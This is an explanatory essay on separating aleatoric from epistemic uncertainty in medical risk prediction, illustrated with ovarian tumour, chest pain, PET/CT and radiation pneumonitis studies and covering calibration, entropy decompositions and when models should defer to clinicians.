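# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in medical prediction, and the limits of classifying uncertainty by its source

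## What a predicted risk means for one patient

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes recorded facts about a patient and returns a probability, such as the probability that she has a certain disease or will die within five years. Doctors use these probabilities to choose treatments and to tell patients what to expect. Statisticians usually divide the uncertainty around such a probability into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. People who work on medical prediction disagree about whether anyone can cleanly separate the two, and about how much the distinction helps in caring for patients.

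Suppose a scan shows that a woman has a tumour on one ovary. Her gynaecologist enters her details into a model and tells her that her risk of cancer is 20%. The risk affects where and how she is treated, because malignant tumours call for a specialised cancer centre, while a benign one may need only follow-up and no operation. The model might be ADNEX, which an international group of ovarian tumour researchers built to help with this choice. It uses nine predictors, which are recorded facts about the patient. According to the systematic review *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, three are clinical (her age, the blood marker CA125 and whether the hospital is an oncology centre) and six come from ultrasound, including the tumour's diameter and the proportion of solid tissue in it.

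The 20% describes a group. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define a patient's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. So about 20 of every 100 women with her age, CA125 level and scan findings should have cancer. Her own tumour is already malignant or benign, and the 20% does not show which. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* states that an estimate of 11% for heart disease means only that 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop it, not that the patient has an 11% chance of it. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, offer doctors similar wording, which begins "In a group of 100 individuals with the same characteristics as you".

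The estimate comes from a training sample, a set of past patients whose outcomes are known. It may be that none of them matches the woman on all nine predictors, so the developers fit a model, an equation that links predictors to outcomes across the whole sample. The equation gives a value for her combination of predictors even if few or no patients in the sample had it.

### The reference class problem

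Changing the predictors changes the group, and usually the risk as well. Adding family history of cancer puts the woman in a smaller group with a different cancer rate, and dropping the CA125 test puts her in a larger one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1866, and Barreñada and colleagues conclude from it that truly individual risks do not exist.

Two models that perform about equally well overall can give the same patient very different risks. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews Lemeshow and colleagues' comparison of two models for death in intensive care, Apache II and MPM II, on 11,320 patients. The models performed about equally well by the usual measures, and on average their predictions differed by only one percentage point. But for 19.8% of patients they differed by more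 than 20 points, and for another 19.1% by between 10 and 20. Stern attributes the disagreement to the choice of predictors, since Apache II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, but they share only three. The developers also built the models years apart and on different patients, so the choice of predictors may not account for all of the disagreement.

Stern's toy example removes that doubt. Six patients enter a study, and three of them will have the event. A method sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom will have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom will. Nine sortings fit this description, all equally accurate. No patient is in the same group in all nine. A patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group in six sortings and the low-risk group in the other three.

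Adding more predictors may not make a patient's predicted risk settle on one value. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates this with Sam, a man who may or may not die in the next 12 months. Each added detail shrinks the group of people who match Sam, until only Sam is left, and a group of one gives no useful frequency. Dawid sees no clear reason why the figure should settle before that point, and little evidence that it does. He still thinks the frequency among people "like Sam" can be extremely helpful, provided nobody treats it as definitive for Sam.

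Some philosophers don't see this as a defect. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things that people construct, and on that view the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because there is no single true figure to find. Hájek, by contrast, argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem affect most interpretations of probability, including the one that treats it as a degree of belief. The dispute changes little for the woman. Her 20% is a risk given nine particular predictors, and Stern advises saying so whenever one quotes such a figure.

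Patients run into the same difficulty. *'People like you?'* reports interviews with people with hypertension, around half of whom doubted that a risk tool could apply to them personally. Many of these doubters distrusted the phrase "people who are similar to you" because they expected those people not to be similar enough.

### Two readings of the same 20%

Even with the predictors fixed, the 20% figure can rest on very different amounts of evidence. The training sample may have included thousands of women much like this one, a fifth of whom had cancer. Or it may have included only a handful, in which case the equation's 20% would be mostly an extrapolation from women who are not much like her.

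Both situations occur within a single model. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) measure the evidence behind a prediction by its effective sample size, the number of similar patients it is effectively based on. For a predicted risk p, they divide the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), by the variance of the prediction. They estimate the variance of the prediction by refitting the model many times on simulated data and recording how much the patient's predicted risk varies. In a logistic regression model (a standard equation for yes-or-no outcomes) fitted to 23,034 heart attack patients, the median effective sample size was 2,532 and the smallest was 12.

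If the woman's 20% were based on those two numbers, a 95% interval for a proportion (Wilson's method) would run from about 18% to 22% in the first case and from about 6% to 48% in the second. Intervals as wide as the second occur in practice. When Riley and colleagues fitted a model to only 500 heart attack patients, it gave one person an estimate of 24% with an interval from 8% to 58%. Even these intervals are calculated as if the model were correct, so they can leave out much of the uncertainty, as Barreñada and colleagues found in an experiment on ovarian tumours.

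Predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome being predicted for one patient. Its aleatoric part is the uncertainty that would remain even if the gynaecologist knew the true outcome probabilities, given the chosen predictors. Someone quite sure that 20 in 100 such women have cancer still cannot tell whether this woman is one of them. The epistemic part comes from not knowing those true probabilities. It falls from large to small as the data grow from a handful of similar patients to thousands.

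Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the toss of a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Even the best model can only give heads a 50% chance, and studying the coin further will not improve that prediction. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a person who knows no Swahili and is asked whether *kichwa* means head or tail. She may be just as unsure, but she could find the answer in a dictionary (it means head). The terms come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. They reached machine learning from probability theory and engineering risk analysis, where Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) are the usual references.

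People often call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" and aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible". But what counts as reducible depends on the model one holds fixed, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman insist. The labels also don't show how long the reduction would take. Data on a few thousand more patients would narrow the woman's interval, but they probably won't arrive before she has to decide about surgery.

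A risk of "20%" alone does not show which reading applies. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, argue that medical risk scores reflect uncertainty about the outcome but do not necessarily capture the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. One common remedy is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Popat and Ive (2023), in *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, describe the usual method for neural networks, which is to train each one on the same data from a different random starting point and then average their predictions. The average alone hides any disagreement, since predictions of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21% have the same 20% average as predictions of 5,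 10, 15, 25 and 45%. Agreement between models can also mislead. When Meijerink and colleagues trained ensembles of five models on intensive care records, the ensembles did poorly at flagging patients from groups missing from the training data.

### Why good calibration does not settle one patient's risk

To show that predicted risks are trustworthy, developers usually cite calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies in groups of patients. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for cardiac surgery, explains that if a well-calibrated model assigns a group of patients a 10% risk of death, about 10% of them die. Calibration matters because, when it is poor, every decision that depends on the size of the risk relies on misleading numbers.

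Calibration is a check on groups, though. Suppose a model gives 200 women a risk of 20%, and 40 of them turn out to have cancer. The model is perfectly calibrated for that group. Suppose also that a further test would have split them into 100 women with a cancer rate of 5% and 100 with a rate of 35%. The 20% was right for the group as a whole, but it was four times too high for half of the women and 15 percentage points too low for the rest.

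Dawid illustrates this with weather forecasters. Where it rains every second day, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening is well calibrated but tells his viewers nothing about tomorrow. A forecaster who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right is also well calibrated. Dawid therefore requires calibration within every subset of days that the forecaster could pick out using his own information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain. Any two forecasters who pass this test with the same information must agree in the long run, so the test nearly determines the probability for each day, though only relative to that information. Dawid adds that these probabilities are typically impossible to compute.

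Medical validation studies work at a much coarser level, grouping patients by predicted risk. In a breast cancer example from Riley and colleagues, the interval for the actual recurrence rate among women with a predicted risk of 80% runs from 78% to 100%. Every woman with that predicted risk gets the same interval, whether her combination of predictor values is common or unusual.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) finds no argument for inferring what a score means for each member of a group from its calibration within that group, though writers on algorithmic fairness often make this inference. Calibration data can still count heavily against a model. As *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out, nobody can measure an individual probability, but anyone with enough data can measure the average outcome in a large group, and if that average contradicts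 the model's predictions, the model must be wrong. If the model passes that test, the woman's own 20% is still about as uncertain as it was before.

### From a risk to a decision

The woman needs the predicted risk to help her make a choice. A decision threshold is the risk above which clinicians recommend an action, such as referral for surgery. For ovarian tumours a common threshold is 10%, which the NHS clinics in *Mixed-methods evaluation of the implementation of IOTA-ADNEX ultrasound triage* used. The Danish study *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI* followed 966 patients and compared thresholds from 1% to 30%. Outside the specialist hospital it favoured 15%, which caught about 63% of the malignant tumours while referring about 14% of patients.

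Patients may have their own risk thresholds for accepting treatment. *The use and drawbacks of risk-grouping in prediction models* describes two hypothetical patients, one who fears cancer enough to accept further treatment at a 5% risk of recurrence, and another who dislikes treatment enough to refuse it until the risk passes 35%. At a predicted risk of 20%, the first would accept treatment and the second would refuse it, and neither would be making a mistake.

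The woman with the ovarian tumour has a predicted risk of 20%, which is above both the British and the Danish threshold. If the estimate is based on thousands of similar patients, its interval runs from 18% to 22%, also above both thresholds. If it is based on only a dozen, the interval runs from 6% to 48% and includes both thresholds. Her gynaecologist can then tell her that the uncertainty is epistemic, because the data include too few women like her. She still has to choose between having an operation and waiting, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant when someone is forced to decide.

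## The case for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in medicine

Doctors seldom have to decide on the spot. A gynaecologist whose patient has a 20% risk of cancer can show the scan to a more experienced colleague, order another test or repeat the ultrasound in a few weeks. The case for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty rests on this freedom. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that people can often refuse or postpone a decision, or act to reduce their uncertainty. It then helps to know whether there is anything left to find out, which a single probability does not show.

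### Two coins with the same probability

In *Reliable Classification*, Senge, Bösner and colleagues (2014) use two coins to explain the problem. A woman knows that one coin is fair but knows nothing about the other, which may land heads always, never, or at any rate in between. Her probability of heads is one half for both. That is a fact about the fair coin, but for the unknown coin it results from the standard Bayesian calculation, which averages over every possible bias, so the biases towards heads and tails cancel out.

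Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, object on the same grounds to using equal probabilities to represent ignorance, because this makes a complete lack of knowledge indistinguishable from precise knowledge that all outcomes are equally likely. They add that a model that outputs a single probability has no epistemic uncertainty by construction, since its user treats that one model as if it were certainly right.

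The difference between the coins matters when the woman can learn more before she bets. Suppose she sees a long record of each coin's earlier tosses. She will still be wrong half the time about the fair coin. For the unknown coin, the record shows which side comes up more often. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, betting on that side cuts her expected error rate from 50% to 25%.

Suppose two patients each have a 50% risk of heart disease, but the first patient's figure is based on thousands of similar patients and the second's on hardly any. The first patient's doctor would learn nothing new from more records of the same kind, so she has to weigh the harm of treating a healthy person against the harm of missing the disease. The second patient's doctor has a reason to look for more information before weighing those harms. Senge and colleagues suggest that a doctor who lacks knowledge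 about a disease might consult the literature or ask a colleague, and she can usually do either before deciding.

### When a model should abstain

A model abstains when it withholds its prediction so that a person can decide or gather more information. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that medical models should be able to abstain, much as doctors ask for a second opinion on an unusual case. They found that four of the most widely cited medical machine learning models published since 2016 had no way to do so.

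Kompa and colleagues refitted a logistic regression model of heart disease risk on 1,000 random resamples of its data and recorded how much each patient's predicted risk varied. One patient's risk was 55% and another's was 65%. The second prediction was less stable, with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points against 7.6, so they would flag the second patient as needing more information. A doctor who saw only the predicted risks would worry more about the first patient's, because it is closer to 50%. Kompa and colleagues expect a good model's uncertainty to be high whenever a patient is unlike its training sample, such as when a model that locates organs on MRI scans is given a scan of someone whose organs are mirrored left to right.

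The simplest rule for abstaining does not need the aleatoric–epistemic split, though. In Kompa and colleagues' version, the penalty is 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one, and α, which is between 0 and 1, for abstaining. If the predicted risk is p, a model that predicts the likelier outcome is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so it should abstain when that probability exceeds α. If α is 0.3, it abstains on every risk between 30% and 70%, which includes both coins and both of the patients with a 50% risk.

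Supporters of the distinction can reply that this rule penalizes every abstention equally, regardless of what happens next. A specialist who knows the second patient's condition may be able to revise the risk from 50% to 10% or 90%. Referring the first patient takes up the specialist's time and leaves the risk at 50%, unless the specialist learns something that the predictors don't include. On this argument, epistemic uncertainty indicates how much a second opinion would help.

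Recent advice to developers follows this reasoning. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) treats epistemic uncertainty as a sign that a model should abstain, and says that aleatoric uncertainty helps clinicians recognise ambiguous cases that need additional evaluation. A tutorial from the imaging research group CREATIS-MYRIAD (2026) similarly says that high epistemic uncertainty means the prediction is unreliable, and that when aleatoric uncertainty is high, the clinician can run other tests to clear up the ambiguity.

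But the advice about tests is inconsistent. Senge and colleagues illustrate *epistemic* uncertainty with a doctor who starts out completely ignorant about a patient and becomes less so with every test result, whereas CREATIS-MYRIAD recommends tests as the response to *aleatoric* uncertainty. A doctor who hears only that the uncertainty is aleatoric can therefore conclude that more patients described by the same predictors would not help, but not that there is nothing left to find out. Researchers have examined whether doctors draw the right conclusion in practice in a survey of prescribing clinicians.

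### How to compute the split

To calculate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, researchers need more than one predicted probability for each patient. Many get these by training an ensemble of models. Others use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one neural network many times and randomly switches off some of its units each time.

The most common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

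H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the standard calculation. One first averages the models' probabilities and takes the entropy of the average, which is the total uncertainty. One then takes the entropy of each model's probability separately and averages the results. This is the aleatoric part, because if one of the models were exactly right, its own entropy would be all the uncertainty that remained. The epistemic part is the difference:

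total entropy = expected entropy (aleatoric) + mutual information (epistemic)

Mutual information is the number of bits that one would expect to learn about the patient's outcome by finding out which model is right.

Suppose all the models give a patient a probability of 0.5. The total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with the fair coin. Now suppose half of the models give 0.1 and half give 0.9. The average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.469 bits. That part is aleatoric, and the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. Finding out which half of the models is right would cut the chance of a wrong prediction from 50% to 10%.

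Variance gives a second way to split the total. If the outcome counts as 1 when the patient has the disease and 0 when she does not, its variance is p(1 − p), and

total variance = average of p(1 − p) over the models (aleatoric) + variance of p between the models (epistemic)

When half of the models give 0.1 and half give 0.9, each model's own variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Every prediction is 0.4 from the average of 0.5, so the variance between models is 0.4² = 0.16. The two add up to 0.25, the variance of an outcome with a probability of 0.5.

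Sale and colleagues show that both formulas can be derived from a penalty for inaccurate predictions. The total uncertainty is the smallest penalty a forecaster can expect given what she knows now. The aleatoric part is the penalty she could still expect if she knew the true probability, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. A logarithmic penalty gives the entropy formula, and a squared-error penalty gives the variance formula.

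The table applies both to these two cases and to the two ensembles from the previous section whose predictions average 20%.

| Predictions for one patient | Entropy in bits: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 1 = 0.469 + 0.531 | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 |
| 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.722 = 0.722 + less than 0.001 | 0.16 = 0.15996 + 0.00004 |
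| 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.722 = 0.634 + 0.088 | 0.16 = 0.14 + 0.02 |

In the last row, the models' predictions range from 5% to 45%. For the woman with the ovarian tumour, some of these would fall below both the British and the Danish referral thresholds, and others above both. Yet only about an eighth of the total uncertainty counts as epistemic. With yes-or-no outcomes, the aleatoric part is usually larger unless the models give nearly opposite predictions, so a small epistemic share does not mean that a predicted risk is reliable. The share also depends on the formula. When half of the models predict 0.1 and half 0.9, the epistemic share is 53% by entropy and 64% by variance. Critics have also proved that such measures can conflict with the definitions they are based on.

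Developers already use the entropy formula to decide when a model should abstain. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), five networks estimate the chance that a thyroid nodule is malignant, and images with high mutual information go to a radiologist. The study treats mutual information as a score for disagreement among the networks and a "proxy for epistemic uncertainty", and does not claim to separate the two kinds of uncertainty completely. That caution seems right, because the ensembles tested by Meijerink and colleagues were poor at flagging patients unlike those in the training data.

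### Chest pain in general practice

Senge and colleagues, including Hüllermeier and several family physicians at the University of Marburg, published one of the early attempts to calculate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately for real patients. To avoid averaging, they replaced the single probability for each patient with two scores, one for how plausible it is that the patient has the disease and one for how plausible it is that the patient does not. The two scores need not add up to 1.

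The method treats disease as plausible if at least one model both fits the training data well and gives the patient a high probability of disease. It measures a model's fit by dividing the model's likelihood (how probable it makes the observed data) by the likelihood of the best-fitting model. If the model gives the patient a probability p of disease, its support for disease is 2p − 1, or 0 if p is below one half. Each model is scored by the lower of its fit and its support, and the plausibility of disease is the highest score among the models. The plausibility of no disease is calculated the same way, with 1 − p in place of p. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two plausibilities, which is the extent to which both answers are plausible. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger plausibility, which is the extent to which neither answer has good support.

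This method does distinguish the two coins. Nothing rules out that the unknown coin always lands heads, or always lands tails, so both plausibilities are 1 and the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Only one model fits the fair coin, and it gives heads and tails equal probability, so both plausibilities are 0 and the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Tossing the unknown coin gradually turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty. After five heads in ten tosses, the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.41 and an aleatoric uncertainty of about 0.59. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, it gives about 0.18 and 0.82. The total stays at 1 because even someone who knows a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss.

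The patients came from an earlier study in which 74 general practitioners recruited people aged 35 or over with chest pain. The doctors estimated the probability that coronary heart disease was the cause. After six months of follow-up, a panel of a cardiologist, a general practitioner and a researcher decided each diagnosis. Of the 1,199 patients, 135 had the disease. Senge and colleagues used five yes-or-no predictors, such as whether the pain depended on exercise and whether the patient thought it came from the heart. That allows only 32 combinations. They tried two models, a logistic regression and a table of the disease rate for each combination.

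Splitting the uncertainty did not make the predictions worse. Logistic regression classified 92.1% of patients correctly with or without the split, and the table classified about 91.5% correctly. Predicting a non-cardiac cause for every patient would have been correct for 88.7%. As the training sample grew, epistemic uncertainty fell, while aleatoric uncertainty rose slightly and then levelled off at about 0.1. In the table, epistemic uncertainty was highest for the rarest combinations, with a rank correlation of −0.91 between uncertainty and group size. For logistic regression the correlation was only −0.15, because that model also learns about a rare combination from patients who share some of its features. To do this, it assumes that each predictor contributes independently of the others. The method does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong, and if it is, the epistemic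 uncertainty is too low.

These results show that the epistemic score behaves as the definition requires. The results that matter more to a doctor concern only total uncertainty, the sum of the two scores. Its rank correlation with the doctors' own uncertainty was just over 0.5 for logistic regression and 0.43 for the table. Senge and colleagues also drew accuracy-rejection curves, which plot accuracy on the remaining patients as more of the uncertain ones are set aside. Accuracy rose for both models and for the doctors, who were less accurate overall but seemed to know when they were unsure. So many of the patients whom models and doctors got wrong had high total uncertainty. The study did not test whether knowing the kind of uncertainty would have helped a doctor decide whom to refer, and nobody had asked the doctors which kind they felt.

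### Tumours on PET/CT scans

Ten years later, Hüllermeier's group made the same case for medical images. In *Towards Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, Löhr, Ingrisch and Hüllermeier (2024) complain that most uncertainty measures in medical imaging do not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. The paper uses PET/CT scans, which show both metabolic activity and anatomy, to illustrate how the distinction could help in clinical decisions.

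Sale and colleagues, who include Löhr and Hüllermeier, ran a companion experiment. They extracted 96,000 two-dimensional images from 1,014 whole-body scans, 501 from patients with lymphoma, melanoma or lung cancer and 513 from people without malignant tumours. They trained five neural networks to assign each image to one of the three cancers or to none. They calculated both kinds of uncertainty separately for each diagnosis, because a mistake about one disease can be more harmful than a mistake about another.

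Sale and colleagues discuss in detail one image from a patient with several tumours. Aleatoric uncertainty was low and epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma, while both were high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They propose that a medical expert could label more images of lung cancer and lymphoma, without spending time on the other classes. This advice is useful to the model's developers but does little for the patient in the image, who needs a diagnosis before anyone has retrained the networks.

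Sale and colleagues also drew accuracy-rejection curves for the scans. With most of their uncertainty measures, accuracy rose steadily as they set aside the more uncertain images, and the new measures behaved much like the usual entropy ones. A year later, *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) still described the entropy approach as underexplored in real diagnosis, because earlier work had tried it on synthetic data and on well-defined tasks such as classifying everyday photographs.

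### Lung inflammation after radiotherapy

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a clinical decision. Radiation pneumonitis is lung inflammation that can develop weeks or months after chest radiotherapy. It limits the dose doctors can safely give and, in rare cases, leads to respiratory failure. Yang and colleagues built a model that predicts the risk before treatment from a CT scan and the planned radiation dose distribution. They evaluated it on 416 patients from RTOG 0617, a multi-centre lung cancer trial, and 213 patients from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York.

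The model ranked a patient who developed the complication above one who did not 86% of the time in the trial and 89% at Mount Sinai. To separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, Yang and colleagues ran the network 100 times for each patient with Monte Carlo dropout. They also estimated a third component, label uncertainty, which arises because doctors sometimes grade or record the complication inconsistently.

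Aleatoric uncertainty was the largest component in both groups. Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty peaked for patients with a predicted risk near 50% and shrank as the predicted risk approached 0% or 100%. Yang and colleagues infer that much of the uncertainty may reflect differences in how patients respond to radiation, and that a more complex model or a larger training sample is unlikely to remove it.

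Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. The variance p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%. The variance between predictions cannot exceed the total variance, so predictions cannot differ much for a patient whose average risk is close to 0% or 100%. A doctor can therefore already guess roughly from the predicted risk which patients will have high uncertainty of both kinds.

Yang and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty as a variance but epistemic uncertainty as a standard deviation, which is the square root of a variance, so the two can't be compared directly. One patient had a predicted risk of 52.1%, an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.226 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.152. On these figures, the epistemic part is 40% of the total. Squaring 0.152 gives a variance of 0.023, which lowers the epistemic share to 9% and makes the dominance of aleatoric uncertainty even clearer. But the epistemic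 standard deviation is still about 15 percentage points of predicted risk, which is a lot for anyone choosing a radiation dose.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the uncertainty estimates could improve decisions. They used net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly flags as high-risk and subtracts those it flags wrongly, weighted according to the decision threshold. Across the thresholds they examined, the model had a higher net benefit than treating every patient, or no patient, as high-risk. When they excluded the quarter or the third of patients with the highest total uncertainty, net benefit among the rest was higher still.

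Supporters of abstention would predict this result, but it is weak evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because Yang and colleagues, like Senge and colleagues, ranked patients by total uncertainty. The comparison also leaves out what happens to the patients whom the model set aside. They still need treatment, and abstaining helps only if their doctors do better with them than the model would have, which the study did not measure.

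In another experiment, which bears more directly on epistemic uncertainty, Yang and colleagues trained the model on the trial patients and applied it to the Mount Sinai patients without retraining. The groups differed a good deal. Of the trial patients, 45% had received intensity-modulated radiotherapy, against 77% at Mount Sinai, and 47% were current smokers, against 16%. If epistemic uncertainty indicates that patients are unlike the training sample, it should have risen. It hardly changed, while the model's ranking got slightly worse, from 86% to 83%. Yang and colleagues take the stable uncertainty as evidence that the model generalises, but it may instead mean that their measure did not detect the differences between the groups.

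Finally, they added a CT scan taken after treatment, which 187 of the Mount Sinai patients had. The share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 88% to 95%. Median epistemic uncertainty fell by about 40%, and median aleatoric uncertainty, which Yang and colleagues describe as irreducible, fell by 40 to 45%. The predicted risk for the patient at 52.1% fell to 1.4%, and that patient did not develop the complication. Another patient's predicted risk rose from 14.1% to 93.8%, and that patient did develop it. Before the later scan was added, the second patient had lower uncertainty of both kinds than the first, so a rule that flags the most uncertain patients would have chosen the first and might well have missed the second. Doctors had ordered the later scans in the six months after radiotherapy to diagnose the inflammation that the model was predicting, so nobody could have used them to plan the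 dose.

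## What Hüllermeier and Waegeman say against a fixed split

Yang and colleagues called aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, yet it fell by 40 to 45% once they gave their model a later scan. In a 2021 survey in *Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already explained how this can happen. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part of the total, but admit that this definition looks "somewhat blurry upon closer inspection" because developers can change what information the model receives.

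Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They want researchers to make it more often, and they spend most of the survey on methods for doing so. Medicine comes up three times, all near the start: as a field where errors are dangerous, as the setting of the chest pain study by Senge and colleagues, and in a remark about what a patient wants to know. The later sections explain the mathematics of many methods, including the one from the chest pain study, but add nothing about patients or doctors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman don't criticise clinical practice or advise anyone on it.

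Bayesian statisticians often argue that a single probability is enough, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that this may be right for forced decisions. In standard decision theory, the expected harm of operating or waiting depends only on the average of the risks the surgeon thinks possible, not on how far apart they are. The survey's other qualifications apply even when there is time to find out more.

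### What has to stay fixed

Whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what one holds fixed, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the setting. In a medical model, the setting consists of the predictors, the possible outcomes, the family of equations from which the developers choose, and the population that the patients come from. If all four stay the same, new information can come only from adding training patients, which reduces epistemic uncertainty but leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged.

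Developers can change the setting, though, most obviously by adding a predictor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make an exception even for the coin toss, their survey's standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. They say that no further information would help to predict it, but add in brackets "except Laplace's demon", an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle. So the toss is random for people who cannot measure exactly how the coin leaves the hand.

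### A second blood marker

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a diagram to show the effect of adding a predictor. Two classes of points overlap along one axis, and a second axis separates them completely.

In a hypothetical clinical version, blood marker A ranges from 40 to 80 in people with a disease and from 20 to 60 in people without it. The groups overlap between 40 and 60, and half of the people with a level of 50 have the disease. A model that uses only marker A therefore estimates a 50% risk for a patient with a level of 50. Training on a million more patients would not change this estimate, so the uncertainty about the patient's diagnosis is entirely aleatoric.

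Now the laboratory measures marker B in the same blood sample. Its values also overlap between the groups, but B is always lower than A in people with the disease and always higher than A in people without it. If two patients both have 50 on A, the one with 40 on B has the disease and the one with 60 on B does not. Anyone who knows this rule has no uncertainty left about either patient.

The developers don't know the rule at first and must learn it from data. Suppose that 100 people in their training sample have a level of A near 50, and that 50 have the disease. The 95% interval for the risk runs from 40% to 60%. Only four of the 100 also have a level of B near 40, and all four have the disease. The interval for people with both values runs from 51% to 100%. It is more than twice as wide as the first, but now more patients would help. With 40 such people, all ill, the interval would run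 from 91% to 100%.

Adding marker B has turned aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. The reverse happens at a hospital that cannot measure B and must use the model with A alone. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that both kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting. They say that extra predictors generally reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model is harder to fit and needs more data.

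The amount of data needed can grow very fast as markers are added. If developers sort each marker into five levels, one marker gives five groups of patients and two markers give 25. Nine markers, the number of predictors in ADNEX, would give almost two million groups. Nobody has data on that many women with ovarian tumours. Developers instead fit an equation, which requires far fewer patients but relies on assumptions that may be wrong.

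### Another test or more patients

Waegeman later developed the argument with three co-authors. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, prove that a new kind of test can never raise the average aleatoric uncertainty, measured as entropy. For markers A and B, their result is

entropy given A and B = entropy given A − information that B adds about the outcome

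The last term cannot be negative. If B adds no information, the entropy stays the same and the developers have complicated their model for no benefit.

The proof concerns the average over patients, and a single patient's aleatoric uncertainty can still rise. Suppose 100 women each have a risk of 10%, or an entropy of 0.469 bits. A new test revises the risk to 0% for 80 of them and to 50% for the other 20. The average entropy falls to 0.2 bits, but for each of the 20 women it more than doubles, to 1 bit, so the added information makes their outcomes less certain.

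Hoarau and colleagues also propose a procedure for choosing between more tests and more training data. The model first uses conformal prediction to list the diagnoses it cannot rule out. This method makes the list long enough to include the right diagnosis for a chosen share of patients, such as 95%. If only one diagnosis is left, the procedure ends. If several are left and epistemic uncertainty is larger, the developers add similar patients with known diagnoses to the training sample. If aleatoric uncertainty is larger, the doctor orders the next test for this patient, starting with cheap ones such as blood and urine tests, then scans. If the tests run out while several diagnoses remain, the model abstains.

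For a doctor, this reverses the usual labels. She may soon be able to reduce the "irreducible" uncertainty by ordering a test. Reducing the "reducible" kind requires data on other patients, which Hoarau and colleagues acknowledge may not be available when the model has to make its prediction.

The procedure's weak point is its comparison of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hoarau and colleagues assume that the two are on the same scale and equally important, which they call a reasonable default. But they also show that epistemic entropy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of patients n grows. For a yes-or-no outcome, their approximation gives about 0.72/n bits if n is Thomassen and colleagues' effective sample size. The woman whose 20% risk is based on only 12 similar patients would have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.06 bits out of a total of 0.72, so the procedure would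 send her for another test. That may be good advice, but her epistemic uncertainty comes out small even though the interval for her risk runs from 6% to 48%.

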